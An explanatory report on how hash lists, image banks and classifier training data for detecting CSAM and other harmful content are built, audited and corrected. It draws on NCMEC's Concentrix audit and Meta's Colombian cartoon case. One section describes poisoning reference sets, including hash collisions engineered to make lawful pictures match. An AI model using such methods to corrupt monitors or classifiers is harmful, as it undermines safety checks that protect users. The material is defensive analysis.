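# Provenance standards for the reference data that AI monitors and classifiers match against

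## What reference data is and how one wrong entry does harm

Many systems that look for harmful material online work by comparison. A company stores a collection of known bad examples, and when a user uploads a picture or types a message, software checks whether it matches or closely resembles anything in the collection. The collection is called a reference set, and each item in it is an entry. Spam filters, antivirus programs, scanners for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and classifiers that screen requests to AI language models all rely on reference sets.

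At some large companies, scanners find most of what they detect by comparing it with known examples. US companies must report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms* cites Google's estimate that about 90% of the imagery it reports is already known. Meta's *Analyzing the intention behind harm in order to prevent it* gives a similar figure for two months of reports from Facebook and Instagram.

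So the people who choose the entries largely decide what such a system will flag. If a reviewer misjudges one picture, the mistake affects every service that uses the set.

### Four forms of reference set

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, and a *hash list* is a reference set of these fingerprints. Hash lists appeal to companies partly because possessing CSAM is an offence in many jurisdictions, so a company cannot keep a folder of it for comparison. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), in which fourteen security researchers argue against scanning on people's own devices, describes the usual arrangement. NCMEC and its British counterpart, the Internet Watch Foundation, have legal cover to hold the images, and companies receive only the hashes.

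An *in-house image bank* is a company's own collection, built from its moderators' decisions. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) describes a small example. The chat platform Discord judged that a clip was CSAM, and its trust and safety team added the clip's hashes to the company's database without anyone outside the company handling the entry.

A *blocklist* is a list of words, names, addresses or files that trigger blocking or removal when they appear. In 2021, Europol, the European police agency, was using a blocklist of about 5,000 words in several languages, including slang for drugs and guns, according to Abelson and colleagues.

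The remaining form of reference data is the set of *labelled examples* that developers use to train a safety classifier, a model that sorts content into allowed and disallowed. NCMEC values classifiers because they can detect material that nobody has yet confirmed and hashed. Each example slightly changes the model's internal numbers during training, and the finished model contains no searchable list of examples, so it is hard to tell which one caused a given decision. This is a particular problem for developers who retrain classifiers on reported misuse.

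### The life of an entry

Suppose a moderator at one company finds a picture and believes it is illegal. The moderator proposes it to a curator, the organisation that decides what enters and leaves the set, and the company becomes the entry's contributor. A reviewer at the curator looks at the picture and agrees, so the curator computes its hashes and adds the entry to the set.

At this point, somebody should write down where the picture came from, who proposed it, who reviewed it, on what grounds and when. These notes are the entry's provenance record. They matter because the curator may not share the picture itself. Companies that receive the list get a string of characters instead, and they can't check the reviewer's decision until one of their own users uploads a copy of the picture.

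Abelson and colleagues describe how a company then scans content on its servers. The company has already chosen a hashing algorithm and given it to the curator, who returns the list. The servers scan everything users send, and human reviewers may look at suspected matches. The company may report a confirmed match to the police, depending on the material and the local law. The curator updates the list from time to time.

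That sequence has no step for sending a user's objection back to the curator, although an update can delete entries as well as add them. When a user disputes a match, the company can restore the account but leave the entry in place, in which case the next person to post the picture will have the same problem. Or it can tell the curator, who re-examines the entry and removes it.

The curator can quickly delete a wrong entry from the master list, but every company that downloaded the list has to delete it too. A company may also have copied the entry into an in-house bank, or used it to find near copies and added their hashes. Those additions will remain after the original is deleted unless someone recorded where they came from. Deleting a wrong example from a classifier's training data doesn't change the model already in use, so the developers have to retrain it.

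### Exact and near matches

Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the British communications regulator, divides hashes into cryptographic and perceptual ones.

A cryptographic hash identifies exact copies. Changing a single bit of the file changes the whole hash, which Chen, Gan and Yu (2024) call the avalanche effect in *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia*. A match is therefore very strong evidence that two files are identical. The drawback is that a picture no longer matches once someone resizes it or saves it in another format.

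A perceptual hash is supposed to stay nearly the same when a picture still looks nearly the same. *MONET* (2026), a paper about a large image dataset, describes how one common version, pHash, works:

1. Software turns the picture grey and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels.
2. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the small picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine.
3. The software keeps the 64 numbers that describe the broadest patterns and discards the rest.
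4. Each number above the median becomes a 1 and each number below it a 0, which gives a fingerprint of 64 bits.

The software compares two pictures by counting the positions where their fingerprints differ. This count is called the Hamming distance. The operator picks a threshold, and the software treats any pair whose distance is at or below it as a match.

A match can be wrong even when the entry is right. The fingerprint records roughly where a picture is light and dark, and unrelated pictures can share that pattern. *MONET* shows groups of unrelated pictures whose fingerprints are at a distance of just 1. One group includes a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each on a plain background. Another consists of pictures with horizontal stripes. These matches happen because the calculation discards the details that distinguish the pictures, not because a reviewer made a mistake.

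A stricter threshold reduces such errors but misses more real copies. *Dataset Collections* (2026) measured both effects in a search for duplicate medical images, using 5,000 hand-labelled pairs, each made up of an image and its nearest candidate. Within the threshold, 99% of pairs were true duplicates, but so were about a quarter of the sampled pairs beyond it, mostly those just past the threshold. Chen and colleagues describe the general trade-off as one between robustness (tolerance of small changes) and discrimination (the ability to tell different images apart).

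The length of the list matters too. If software compares one harmless upload with *N* entries, and the average chance of a false match in a single comparison is *p*, the expected number of false matches is *N* × *p*. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) applies this to a registry of ten million pictures. To guarantee that a harmless upload has at most a 1% chance of matching anything, *p* must be no more than one in a billion. Even at 1%, a platform that receives a million harmless pictures a day could flag as many as 10,000 of them. A curator who doubles the length of a list can therefore roughly double the false matches, even if every new entry is correct, unless someone tightens the threshold.

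Tightening the match threshold would make perceptual hashes miss more copies, and they already miss many. PDQ is a 256-bit hash that Meta published and that companies use in hash-sharing programmes. In the same benchmark, it found none of the originals after the researchers cropped the pictures to 70% of their width and height.

For CSAM, operators have generally chosen to miss some copies rather than accuse innocent people. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) says that large services set near-matching for very high precision, partly to spare human reviewers. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review*, which covers intimate images shared without consent, says that a provider that sets its matching to catch more should expect to have people check a larger share of the results.

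### Wrong entry, wrong match, wrong action

When a user loses an account over a harmless picture, any of three faults may be the cause, and each requires a different repair.

A reference set may contain a picture that should never have been added, as happened when a cartoon about the Colombian police entered Meta's image bank. The software is working correctly when it flags every copy of that picture, so the only fix is to remove the entry.

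The match may be wrong even when the entry is correct, as with the bee and the coffee mug. The operator should then keep the entry and change the threshold or add a second check, because deleting the entry would let real copies of illegal material through. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* lists the inaccuracy of the method and the need to trust the integrity of the database as separate limitations.

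A company can also act wrongly when the entry and the match are both right. 404 Media's *Criminals Are Weaponizing Child Abuse Imagery to Ban Discord Servers* reports that members of hacking and fraud groups were uploading abuse imagery to their rivals' servers so that Discord would shut them down. The files were illegal and the fingerprints matched, but the penalty fell on people who had not posted them.

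Word lists blur these lines somewhat. A slang term for a gun may belong on a police blocklist, and the software may find exactly that term in a message, but the sender may be a hunter. Abelson and colleagues expected many such false alarms, including from gun collectors and writers, if anyone ran Europol's list on private phones at scale. It seems best to count these as wrong matches, because the entry stands for a meaning and the software has matched only the spelling.

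Faults also combine. In July 2026 Discord admitted that it had wrongly banned about 8,400 accounts. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the pictures that triggered the bans included chessboards and Minecraft inventory screens. In a statement that the forum user donn reposted in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, Discord explained that its systems compare uploads with known harmful material and that similarity matching can produce false positives. Staff therefore review every flag, and the system is meant only to pause the user's uploads in the meantime. A bug banned users instead and kept the bans in place even after staff had cleared the accounts. This went on from May until the first days of July.

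The bans were plainly wrong, but the cause of the flags is less certain. Perceptual hashes tend to confuse simple layouts such as grids, so false matches to correct entries seem the more likely cause. But users would have seen the same result if someone had added a picture of a grid to the database by mistake. Discord's statement does not identify the entries that matched, so nobody outside the company can tell which happened. An employee with good provenance records could probably find out in an afternoon.

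### Honest error, drift and poisoning

Wrong entries have several causes. One is honest error, where a reviewer misjudges a picture or attaches the right judgement to the wrong file.

Drift makes an entry wrong without anyone having made a mistake. The entry was right when the curator admitted it, but the law or the company's policy has since changed. If a platform bans all footage from some armed group and later decides to allow news reports that include it, hashes added under the ban will go on blocking those reports. The British *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* define a hash as verified if someone had determined that its source was intimate image abuse "at the time the hash was uploaded to a database", so a hash still meets the definition even if the rules later change. A curator can find drifted entries only if the provenance record gives the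 date and the rule that the reviewer applied.

Poisoning means deliberately getting false or harmful entries into a reference set or training set. Abelson and colleagues describe two opposite aims. Some attackers want false alarms, so they try to have harmless content treated as a target, perhaps to get a particular person reported or to hide a censor's targets among abuse images. Others want missed detections. Spammers, for example, have long sent spam to email accounts they control and clicked "not spam", hoping the filter will learn from the click. Someone who could tamper with the material sent to a curator might similarly get a whole class of bad content treated as innocent. False alarms can also lead to missed detections, because people who receive enough of them stop paying attention.

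How easily poisoning can be detected depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants false alarms has to leave something in the set, where an inspector may find it, but one who wants a hash list to miss things may leave only a gap. Inspecting the current entries won't reveal a picture that a bribed reviewer rejected or quietly deleted. To detect this, the curator needs an audit trail, a record of every addition, change and removal that someone else can check later, and it should include rejections too.

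Careful review can still let in a false entry. Abelson and colleagues point out that an attacker could alter an illegal picture so that its perceptual hash also matches a lawful one. A reviewer would correctly approve the illegal picture for the list, and systems that use the list would then flag the lawful picture too.

*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* concedes that perceptual hashing designs are widely vulnerable to attack, but reports no known real-world attack in over a decade of use. This offers limited reassurance about poisoned entries, because the remark concerns attacks on hashing systems generally, and outsiders would be badly placed to notice a poisoned entry in a secret list.

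### Why an accurate list can produce inaccurate matches

Curators tend to describe a list's quality by its entry error rate, the share of entries that do not belong in it. Users are more directly affected by the match error rate, the share of matches that flag material wrongly. The two rates can differ widely, as the following invented example shows.

Suppose a list has 1,000,000 entries, of which 100 are wrong, so the entry error rate is a low 0.01%. Of the wrong entries, 99 are obscure files that each match once a year. The other is a popular picture that users post 50,000 times. The whole list produces 500,000 matches a year.

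| Entries | Number | Matches in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 999,900 | 449,901 |
| Wrong and obscure | 99 | 99 |
| Wrong and popular | 1 | 50,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |

Wrong entries cause 50,099 of the 500,000 matches, so the match error rate is about 10%, a thousand times the entry error rate. In general:

match error rate = entry error rate × (average matches per wrong entry ÷ average matches per entry)

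Here the wrong entries average about 501 matches each, and entries overall average half a match, so the multiplier is about 1,002. The two rates agree only when wrong entries match about as often as entries in general. (The sum also assumes that the software never confuses two different pictures. Wrong matches to right entries would come on top.)

A handful of entries can account for most matches. Meta found that copies of six videos made up more than half of the child-exploitative content it reported in the two months it studied. Those entries were presumably right, so the finding does not show that wrong entries match often. But they may, because people have no reason to hide a harmless picture, and they will share it widely if it is a joke or a news photograph.

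In this example, an auditor who draws 1,000 entries at random has one chance in a thousand of picking the popular picture, and about a 90% chance of finding no wrong entry. A reviewer who draws 20 *matches* at random has about an 88% chance of finding the popular picture at least once. Deleting that entry would cut the match error rate from 10% to about 0.02%. But the companies hold the matches, so the curator can sample them only if the companies report back.

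### Five questions for any reference set

The first question is who proposes entries. A set that takes them from hundreds of companies will catch more than one that relies on a single team, but it also lets more people introduce errors.

A curator may have its own staff examine every file before approving an entry, or it may accept the contributor's word. Two companies can therefore hold the same hash even though very different amounts of human judgement went into approving it.

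The curator should record the grounds for each entry, the date and the contributor's name. Nobody can recognise drift without the grounds and the date, and anyone who discovers a poisoned entry needs the contributor's name to look for others from the same source.

Hardly anyone has usually been able to check the reference data for CSAM, which makes outside access the most awkward question. *Do You See What I See?* (2022) notes that details of NCMEC's database and of PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used perceptual hash, are kept secret so that attackers cannot exploit them, and that this secrecy also prevents independent review. Abelson and colleagues propose a legal safe haven in which qualified outsiders could examine the target images themselves. The American child abuse hash list has had an independent audit, so keeping data from the public need not rule out every outside check.

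Finally, to remove an error everywhere, the curator has to know who received the entry, and the recipients have to apply the correction to their own banks, any entries they derived from the entry and any classifier they trained on it. Someone should also review the cases of users the entry has already harmed, since deleting a hash does not reopen a closed account or withdraw a report to the police.

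## The American child abuse hash list and its independent audit

NCMEC curates the main American list of child abuse hashes. In late 2023 it let an outside contractor, Concentrix, review every file behind the list. Concentrix agreed with NCMEC on about 99.99% of the files, leaving roughly one in 9,000 in doubt.

That is a very low entry error rate. Its reliability depends on how well nine people could examine half a million files in eight weeks, and on what share of today's list they saw.

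### How a file gets onto the list

Companies attach files to the reports they send to NCMEC's CyberTipline. They sent 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, though fewer than half were distinct files. Police also send NCMEC the files they seize from offenders. They had submitted more than 465 million images and videos by March 2026, according to NCMEC's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee (Shehan, 2026, *Testimony of Staca Shehan*).

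NCMEC uses the seized files to work out which children the police have already identified, and it compares material with INTERPOL's database. This helps reviewers with their hardest judgement, which is the child's age. Once the police know who a child is, they can establish the child's age, so nobody has to guess it from the picture.

An analyst labels each new file with the type of content and an estimated age range. NCMEC's software then recognises further copies by their hashes, which spares staff from viewing them again. A wrong label can therefore last a long time.

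Before NCMEC adds a labeled file to the list that companies receive, its analysts review the file at least three times to confirm that it is CSAM. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that had volunteered to use them.

### What a recipient can see about an entry

NCMEC runs several lists side by side. In the documentation for its sharing interface, NCMEC gives companies, police forces and non-profit organisations lists of their own. Companies and non-profits each have one list for CSAM and another for "exploitative" material, meaning pictures of identified victims that may fall short of the legal definition. Non-profits have two more for AI-generated images. A member needs separate permission to read or write in each. (Take It Down, which collects hashes that people submit of their own images, is a separate programme.)

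Keeping the lists separate lets a company choose whose judgement to act on. When a member submits an entry, the software checks only that each hash has the right format. It never receives the picture, so it cannot check whether the picture belongs on the list. NCMEC's three reviews are therefore no evidence about entries that other members submit.

At Google, one employee's decision can be enough to add a hash to the company's collection. In *United States v. Brillhart*, the Eleventh Circuit, a US appeals court, explained that when a file's hash matches nothing in the collection, an employee looks at the file and may add its hash. Google's *Transparency Report* gives the number of hashes the company has contributed to NCMEC's database for others to use.

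The interface shows recipients only part of what a good provenance record would contain:

| Provenance record | What the interface shows |
|---|---|
| Contributor | The submitting member, plus an entry ID that the member chose |
| Date | One timestamp, which changes whenever the member updates the entry |
| Grounds | An optional classification (A1, A2, B1 or B2) and optional labels such as "Known Minor" or "Potential Meme" |
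| Reviewers | No field |
| Origin of the file | No field |
| Removal | A notice with the time, but no reason |

The rest of the entry is the fingerprints, which can include both cryptographic and perceptual hashes. NCMEC may well keep fuller notes internally, but a company that downloads the list can't see how many people reviewed a picture or which country's law they applied. After an update, it also can't see when the picture was first added.

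Only the member that submitted an entry can change or retract it. Other members can vote for or against a fingerprint, choosing a reason from a fixed menu if they vote against it, but their votes do not remove the entry. Many reference sets offer no such way to record an objection. Recipients learn of a retraction when they next query the interface for recent changes.

### Two reviewers or three

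The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) describes a somewhat different process. Its analysts find the material, a team of assessors grades every image and video, and a separate quality assurance team reviews the assessments. The assessors handled 514,831 files in 2025, of which 317,101 were new to the list. The rest, nearly 200,000, were files the IWF already had that went through quality checks or gained better metadata.

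The IWF also exchanges data with the British police's image database. IWF assessors say the exchange is especially useful for pictures of 16- and 17-year-olds, because assessors cannot ask a website to remove a picture unless they are certain it shows a child.

Many people in the field regard agreement among three reviewers as the gold standard. Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026), in *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, compared five organisations that manage hash databases and found that only two always require it. One varies the number of reviewers with the difficulty of the picture, and one leaves the method to its members. The organisation with the largest database went from three reviewers to two after an internal evaluation found that the third added little.

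Requiring a third reviewer to agree keeps more harmless pictures off the list, but it also excludes more real abuse material. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer wrongly approves 5% of harmless pictures and recognises 95% of abuse material, and that their mistakes are independent. Two reviewers will both approve 0.25% of the harmless pictures, while three will all approve only about 0.01%. Two will agree on about 90% of the abuse material, and three on about 86%.

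In practice, reviewers' mistakes are not independent. Rottier and colleagues had Dutch police specialists classify 2,031 images and videos that a colleague had already classified. The reviewers agreed on 89.4% of files when they could not see earlier votes and on 97.1% when they could. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, rose from 0.67 to 0.89.

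The two rounds used different files, which may explain some of the change. But one reviewer admitted to checking the others' answers when in doubt. A third review adds much less if the third reviewer tends to follow the first two.

Even with the votes visible, at least one of the three reviewers dissented on 8.4% of files. Rottier and colleagues discuss this figure as if it were a false positive rate, which seems too strong, since the dissenter may be wrong. But at that rate, a list that requires three matching votes will keep out a fair number of contested files.

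The reviewers disagreed mostly about how old someone was or whether the photographer had meant a pose to be sexual, and more training would not resolve these disagreements. Other disagreements arose when tired reviewers clicked the wrong button.

Rottier and colleagues interviewed 14 experts, of whom seven favored two reviewers and seven favored three. All 14 mentioned the psychological strain of the work, and a third review means that another person has to look at the picture. Rottier and colleagues recommend three blind reviews for material that may be used in a criminal investigation, and usually two for hashes that only trigger removal.

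The American list does not fit neatly into this scheme because companies use it to remove pictures, but a match also leads to a report that may reach the police. That seems a good reason to keep three reviews. There is no public information on whether NCMEC's reviews are blind. NCMEC did not respond when Rottier and colleagues invited it to take part, and its phrase "at least three times" leaves unclear whether three different people do the reviews.

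### One picture under several laws

Some disagreements come from differences in national law rather than from what the reviewer sees. INTERPOL's "baseline" standard covers the clearest cases, in which a real child who appears to be under 13 is involved in or witnessing sexual activity, or the child's genital or anal area is the focus of the picture. According to the IWF, material that meets this standard is illegal in all 196 INTERPOL member countries. National laws differ on material that falls outside it.

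American federal law protects everyone under 18, so a correct entry on NCMEC's list may fall well outside the baseline. Dutch courts allow the police to treat a whole series of pictures as illegal if at least one shows explicit abuse. A reviewer who recognises the series will therefore classify a picture as illegal when a colleague who sees it alone would not. The IWF's list includes 8,988 items of "prohibited imagery", a British legal category that covers drawings and other non-photographic images. Some of those would be wrong entries on the American list.

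An entry error rate therefore means little unless it is clear which law the entries were judged under. The IWF addresses this by attaching enough metadata to each hash for users to sort entries by the laws of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, or by the INTERPOL baseline. A company could instead use only entries that appear on two countries' lists, as Apple once planned, but it would then miss material that only one country had listed.

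### What Concentrix did

In April 2023, NCMEC invited Concentrix, which moderates content for large companies, to bid for the audit, and the two signed a contract that July. Concentrix (2024) reported the results in a letter the following April. The list then held 538,922 unique files, of which 325,885 were videos and 213,037 were images. For each file, Concentrix had to say whether it agreed with NCMEC that the file met the federal definition of child pornography, which broadly covers depictions of people under 18 in sexually explicit conduct.

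Concentrix hired nine moderators, who worked at NCMEC's secure facility in Rochester, New York. NCMEC trained them to use its review system and then, according to Concentrix, gave no further direction. Between 16 October and 8 December 2023 the moderators completed two independent reviews of every file. They found 59 exceptions:

| Moderators' finding | Files |
|---|---|
| Did not meet the federal definition | 50 |
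| Cartoon or anime outside the federal definition | 5 |
| Damaged video that would not play | 2 |
| Sexual content, but unclear whether it showed a child or an adult | 2 |
| Total | 59 |

NCMEC told Concentrix that it had removed all 59 from the list in less than five business days.

Only 55 of these were clearly wrong entries. The damaged videos may have been correct entries originally, but nobody can verify a file that won't play. The entry error rate is about 0.01% whether or not the damaged videos are counted as errors.

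Checking every file was the right choice for a list this clean, because a random sample of 1,000 would probably have contained none of the 59.

NCMEC's *Helping Child Survivors* (2024) adds that Concentrix donated the work, worth $300,000, and that NCMEC hoped the audit would encourage more companies to use the list. So both organisations had reasons to welcome a good result, and the moderators relied on NCMEC's technology and protocols. An auditor that used its own tools would have been more convincing, though none of this shows that the moderators were lenient.

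### Four to six seconds

Concentrix did not publish how long its moderators spent on each file, but its letter gives enough detail for an estimate. The moderators spent about 40–65% of their working week reviewing, with regular breaks to protect their wellbeing. The calculation below also relies on an outsider's assumptions that all nine worked eight-hour days for the full 40 weekdays.

1. Two reviews of 538,922 files make 1,077,844 reviews.
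2. Nine people working eight hours a day for 40 days put in 2,880 hours, or 10,368,000 seconds.
3. If they spent 40% of that time reviewing, each review took 4,147,200 ÷ 1,077,844 ≈ 3.8 seconds.
4. If they spent 65% of it reviewing, each review took 6,739,200 ÷ 1,077,844 ≈ 6.3 seconds.

Any holiday or sick day would make the times shorter still.

An average of five seconds a file is probably enough for most still images, because NCMEC had already filtered the list for clear cases. Moderators who needed only three seconds for nine files out of ten would have had 23 seconds for the tenth. Other reviewers go faster. One of the Dutch police specialists spoke of getting through 120,000 images in a day, about as many reviews as each Concentrix moderator did in eight weeks.

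The audit is weakest on videos, which made up 60% of the files. At that pace, nobody could have watched many of them to the end. A moderator can confirm that a video is illegal from a single clear frame, but has to watch all of it to rule that out. Someone who saw nothing conclusive in the first few seconds might well have trusted NCMEC's listing and moved on.

The moderators were agreeing or disagreeing with a judgement that NCMEC had already made, and a person who clicked "agree" every time would have scored 99.99%. Auditors can test for automatic agreement by mixing in lawful pictures and counting how many the reviewers catch. Concentrix's letter doesn't mention such a test or give the number of files on which its own moderators disagreed.

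Even so, the moderators would have had to be very careless for the list to be bad. Suppose each of them noticed only one wrong entry in ten, and an objection from either reviewer was enough to raise an exception. Two reviews would then have caught 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the wrong entries. Finding 55 would imply about 290 wrong entries in all, or 0.05% of the list.

That calculation again assumes independent mistakes, so it doesn't cover pictures that mislead everyone in the same way.

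### Adults who look young

Reviewers may mistake a young adult for a child. Unless the police have identified the person, looking at the same picture again may not reveal the mistake.

A 2025 order from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Lawshe v. Verizon Communications Inc. et al* recounts a customer's allegations. He said he kept legal pornography in Verizon's cloud storage. In October 2022 one of his pictures matched a hash tagged "apparent" CSAM, and in January 2023 another matched a hash that NCMEC had tagged "unconfirmed". Verizon's contractor, Synchronoss, reported both matches without anyone looking at the pictures, and the second report led to his arrest. He later got the charges dropped.

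At that stage the court had to accept the customer's account as true, including his statement that both pictures plainly showed adults. Pfefferkorn (2025) asked in *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit for Reporting “CSAM” That Wasn’t* why the police had arrested the customer if this was so obvious.

The court ruled that an "apparent" tag obliged the companies to make a report, but an "unconfirmed" tag did not. The parties settled in January 2026, and the court then vacated its order, so the ruling no longer has legal force. The case still shows how much can depend on one word in an entry. If the account is accurate, the "unconfirmed" tag correctly marked the entry as uncertain, and the companies' software ignored it.

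Both matches came before the audit. Concentrix did not identify the files its moderators rejected, so outsiders can't tell whether either picture was among them, or whether either was on the audited list.

### What the audit did not cover

The list has grown substantially since 2023. The Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* describes a project in which this industry group, NCMEC, Google and Meta have hashed known videos in newer formats. The project had processed more than 784,000 videos by the end of 2025, while the audited list contained only 325,885. If all those videos are on the list today, at least 458,000 of them were not part of Concentrix's audit.

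NCMEC's total is 12.1 million hashes, and the audit covered 538,922 files. One file can have several hashes, but the sharing interface allows at most six kinds per image and seven per video, so the audited files could account for only about 3.6 million. Unless NCMEC's total includes other lists, or the audit counted groups of near copies as single files, most of the hashes now in use belong to files that no outsider has checked.

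NCMEC says new entries go through at least three reviews, so there is no particular reason to think they are worse. But its report for 2025 mentions no second audit, and none seems to have appeared in 2026.

The moderators looked at files, and the letter does not mention any recalculation of the hashes. If someone had attached the wrong hash to a genuine abuse image, the moderators would have approved the image and the wrong hash would have stayed on the list. They also could not have noticed material that NCMEC had wrongly left out.

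The audit did not cover entries that companies contribute, the lists of the IWF or any other curator, or the copies of NCMEC's list that other organisations hold. Some of those copies are held outside the 78 companies. Forensic Magazine's *Using the NCMEC Hash Value List as Part of Your Digital Forensics Workflow* reports that Cellebrite, which makes software for examining seized devices, has built NCMEC's hashes into one of its tools. Concentrix's letter covers the removal of the 59 exceptions from NCMEC's own list, but not whether the recipients deleted them too.

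It also doesn't give the number of times those 59 entries had matched. NCMEC receives the companies' reports, so it would be well placed to count how many each wrong entry had caused and tell the police which reports to disregard.

Finally, checking a list's entries cannot detect errors in matching, which can be numerous. In 2025 Amazon scanned public web data for known CSAM before training AI models on it, and reported 1,098,047 matches to NCMEC. Amazon (2026) told a US senator that human reviewers later found 99.60% of the matches to be false, leaving 4,376 real ones. The company retracted the rest.

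Amazon has not said which list it used, but it has explained the errors. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes a spokesperson as saying the company set an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. Amazon says in its transparency report that it scanned billions of items. The software must therefore have wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand, but real abuse material was so much rarer that nearly every match was wrong.

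Police counts of reports that turned out not to be criminal are poor evidence about the quality of a hash list, unless the police record what caused each report. Even with a list that has no errors, such reports can result from a loose matching threshold, a classifier, or a difference between two countries' laws.

For its photo storage service, however, Amazon had people check the matches before it reported anything, and it reported 21,437 images in the same year.

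## Meta's image bank and the Colombian police cartoon

NCMEC let outside moderators check every file behind its list. Meta keeps banks of forbidden images for Facebook and Instagram, and it learns about many wrong entries when users appeal the removal of their posts. In early 2022, one of those banks mistakenly included a cartoon about police violence. Users won 210 appeals over the cartoon, but it stayed in the bank.

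### How a picture enters a bank

Meta calls these collections Media Matching Service banks. Each bank covers one content policy, such as the hate speech policy, or part of one. Meta proposes and approves the entries and acts on the matches, so it can correct a mistake without asking anyone else.

Most of what outsiders know about the banks comes from the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to rule on disputed content decisions. The Board put 26 questions to the company, and the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes the process:

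1. A moderator who is reviewing ordinary posts picks out a picture that seems to belong in a bank.
2. For banks that cover dangerous organisations, two reviewers must agree before the picture goes in. Meta calls this check Dynamic Multi-Review.
3. Software turns the picture into a hash and files it in a particular bank.
4. When a post matches the hash, software takes whatever action Meta has chosen for that bank.

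Meta may delete posts that match one bank and put a warning screen over posts that match another. It also keeps "ignore" banks of harmless pictures that its systems should leave alone, which saves reviewers from judging the same picture repeatedly. If a harmful picture were added to an ignore bank by mistake, the systems could leave up every copy of it, the opposite of what happened with the cartoon.

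Meta can check pictures against a bank as people upload them and block a post before anyone sees it. It can also check posts already on the site, so a reviewer's decision today may delete a post from years ago.

### The cartoon

In September 2020, during protests in Colombia over a police killing, a Facebook user replied to a post with a cartoon that imitated the crest of the National Police. It showed three officers with raised batons beating a person on the ground, above the words "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick".

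The comment stayed up for 16 months. In January 2022 it matched an image in a bank for criminal organisations, and Meta removed it. Only three people had viewed it by then, and nobody had reported it.

When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal but changed its reason, deciding that the cartoon broke its rule on violence and incitement. The user then appealed to the Oversight Board. After the Board selected the case, Meta reviewed the cartoon again, found that it broke neither rule, and restored it about a month after removing it.

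Meta had also removed identical copies that other people posted. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 of the appeals (98%). After the Board took the case, Meta reversed the remaining removals and the strikes and restrictions it had placed on people's accounts.

Meta calculated the total number of removals for the Board but barred the Board from publishing it, saying the number did not accurately reflect the quality of the system. The Board said only that the effect was "extremely disproportionate", even for a company of Meta's size.

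It is also unclear how the cartoon passed review. Meta blamed a mistake by "a human reviewer", but its own rule for this kind of bank requires two. Either a second person made the same mistake or the check did not work as Meta described. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), an American digital rights group, asked in a comment to the Board whether the Colombian government had played any part, since Colombian authorities had asked platforms to take down other material. The Board's decision does not say where the reviewer found the picture. A provenance record with the source and both reviewers' names would have settled these questions.

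### Why 210 successful appeals did not correct the entry

An appeal reviewer decides only whether one post breaks the rules, so a successful appeal restores that post but leaves the image in the bank.

Meta had two automatic alarms running on this bank to catch wrong entries. One flagged banked pictures that were going viral, and the other flagged those whose removal led to many successful appeals. The cartoon set off an alert to Meta's engineers at about the time Meta removed the user's comment, but a month later nobody had reviewed the entry. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had passed the alert on to the people who could judge the picture.

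So Meta had detected the error but failed to act on it. More sensitive detection would not have helped much, because the alert was already with a team that may have had no authority to decide the question.

The case reached the Board only because the user lost their appeal. The 210 people who won theirs had their posts back and little reason to go further. If the reviewer had decided this appeal correctly too, the Board would probably never have heard of the cartoon, and it is unclear how long the entry would have stayed in the image bank.

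The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that Meta should tell users when a match caused a removal and let them appeal against the bank entry as well as the removal. It also said moderators should be able to challenge entries they think are wrong. Under that arrangement, the first of the 210 successful appeals could have led to a review of the entry.

### What the Board asked for

The Board can order Meta to restore a post, but its wider recommendations are not binding. It made three in this case, and Meta replied to them in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* gives the status of each recommendation as of 5 June 2026.

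| Recommendation | Meta's reply in November 2022 | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess entries with high rates of appeal and of successful appeal | Accepted in part | Complete |
| Limit the time between flagging an entry for review and removing it | Accepted in part, with separate limits for each bank | In progress |
| Publish the rate of wrong entries for each content policy | Refused | No further updates |

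Meta calls a recommendation "complete" when it will publish no more updates on it, whether it has implemented the recommendation fully or partially. The Board had set a stricter test, which required Meta to tell it the appeal rates that trigger a review and to confirm publicly that the mechanism covers every bank that targets forbidden content. In 2022, Meta said that alerts ran across "most banks".

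The company explained that no single team runs the banks, so it could not impose one solution everywhere. Some teams could already pull out entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours. Others were still building the tools, and Meta described several:

- An "appeals circuit breaker" pauses a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals, provided that successes are frequent enough relative to failures. Staff then review the entry.
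- A diagnostic tool helps staff tell whether errors come from the matching software or from a reviewer who banked the wrong picture.
- A "hygiene sweep" uses appeals to look for patterns in the causes of wrong removals. In 2022 Meta was in the early stages of testing it and rolling it out.

In its update on the case for the second half of 2024, Meta did not mention the hygiene sweep but described a newer system that looks for "spikes", meaning pictures in the bank that suddenly match a large volume of harmless posts. The system suspends action on the picture until staff review it, which they are expected to do within 36 hours. If the picture is harmless, they remove it from the bank.

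Under this procedure, the January 2022 alert would have stopped further removals of the cartoon immediately, even if reviewers had then taken a month. But the 36-hour target covers only the review of the entry, whereas the Board had asked for a target that ran until the content was restored. Meta was still working on guidance for restoring posts that a wrong entry had already removed. It has also not published figures on how often its staff meet the 36-hour target.

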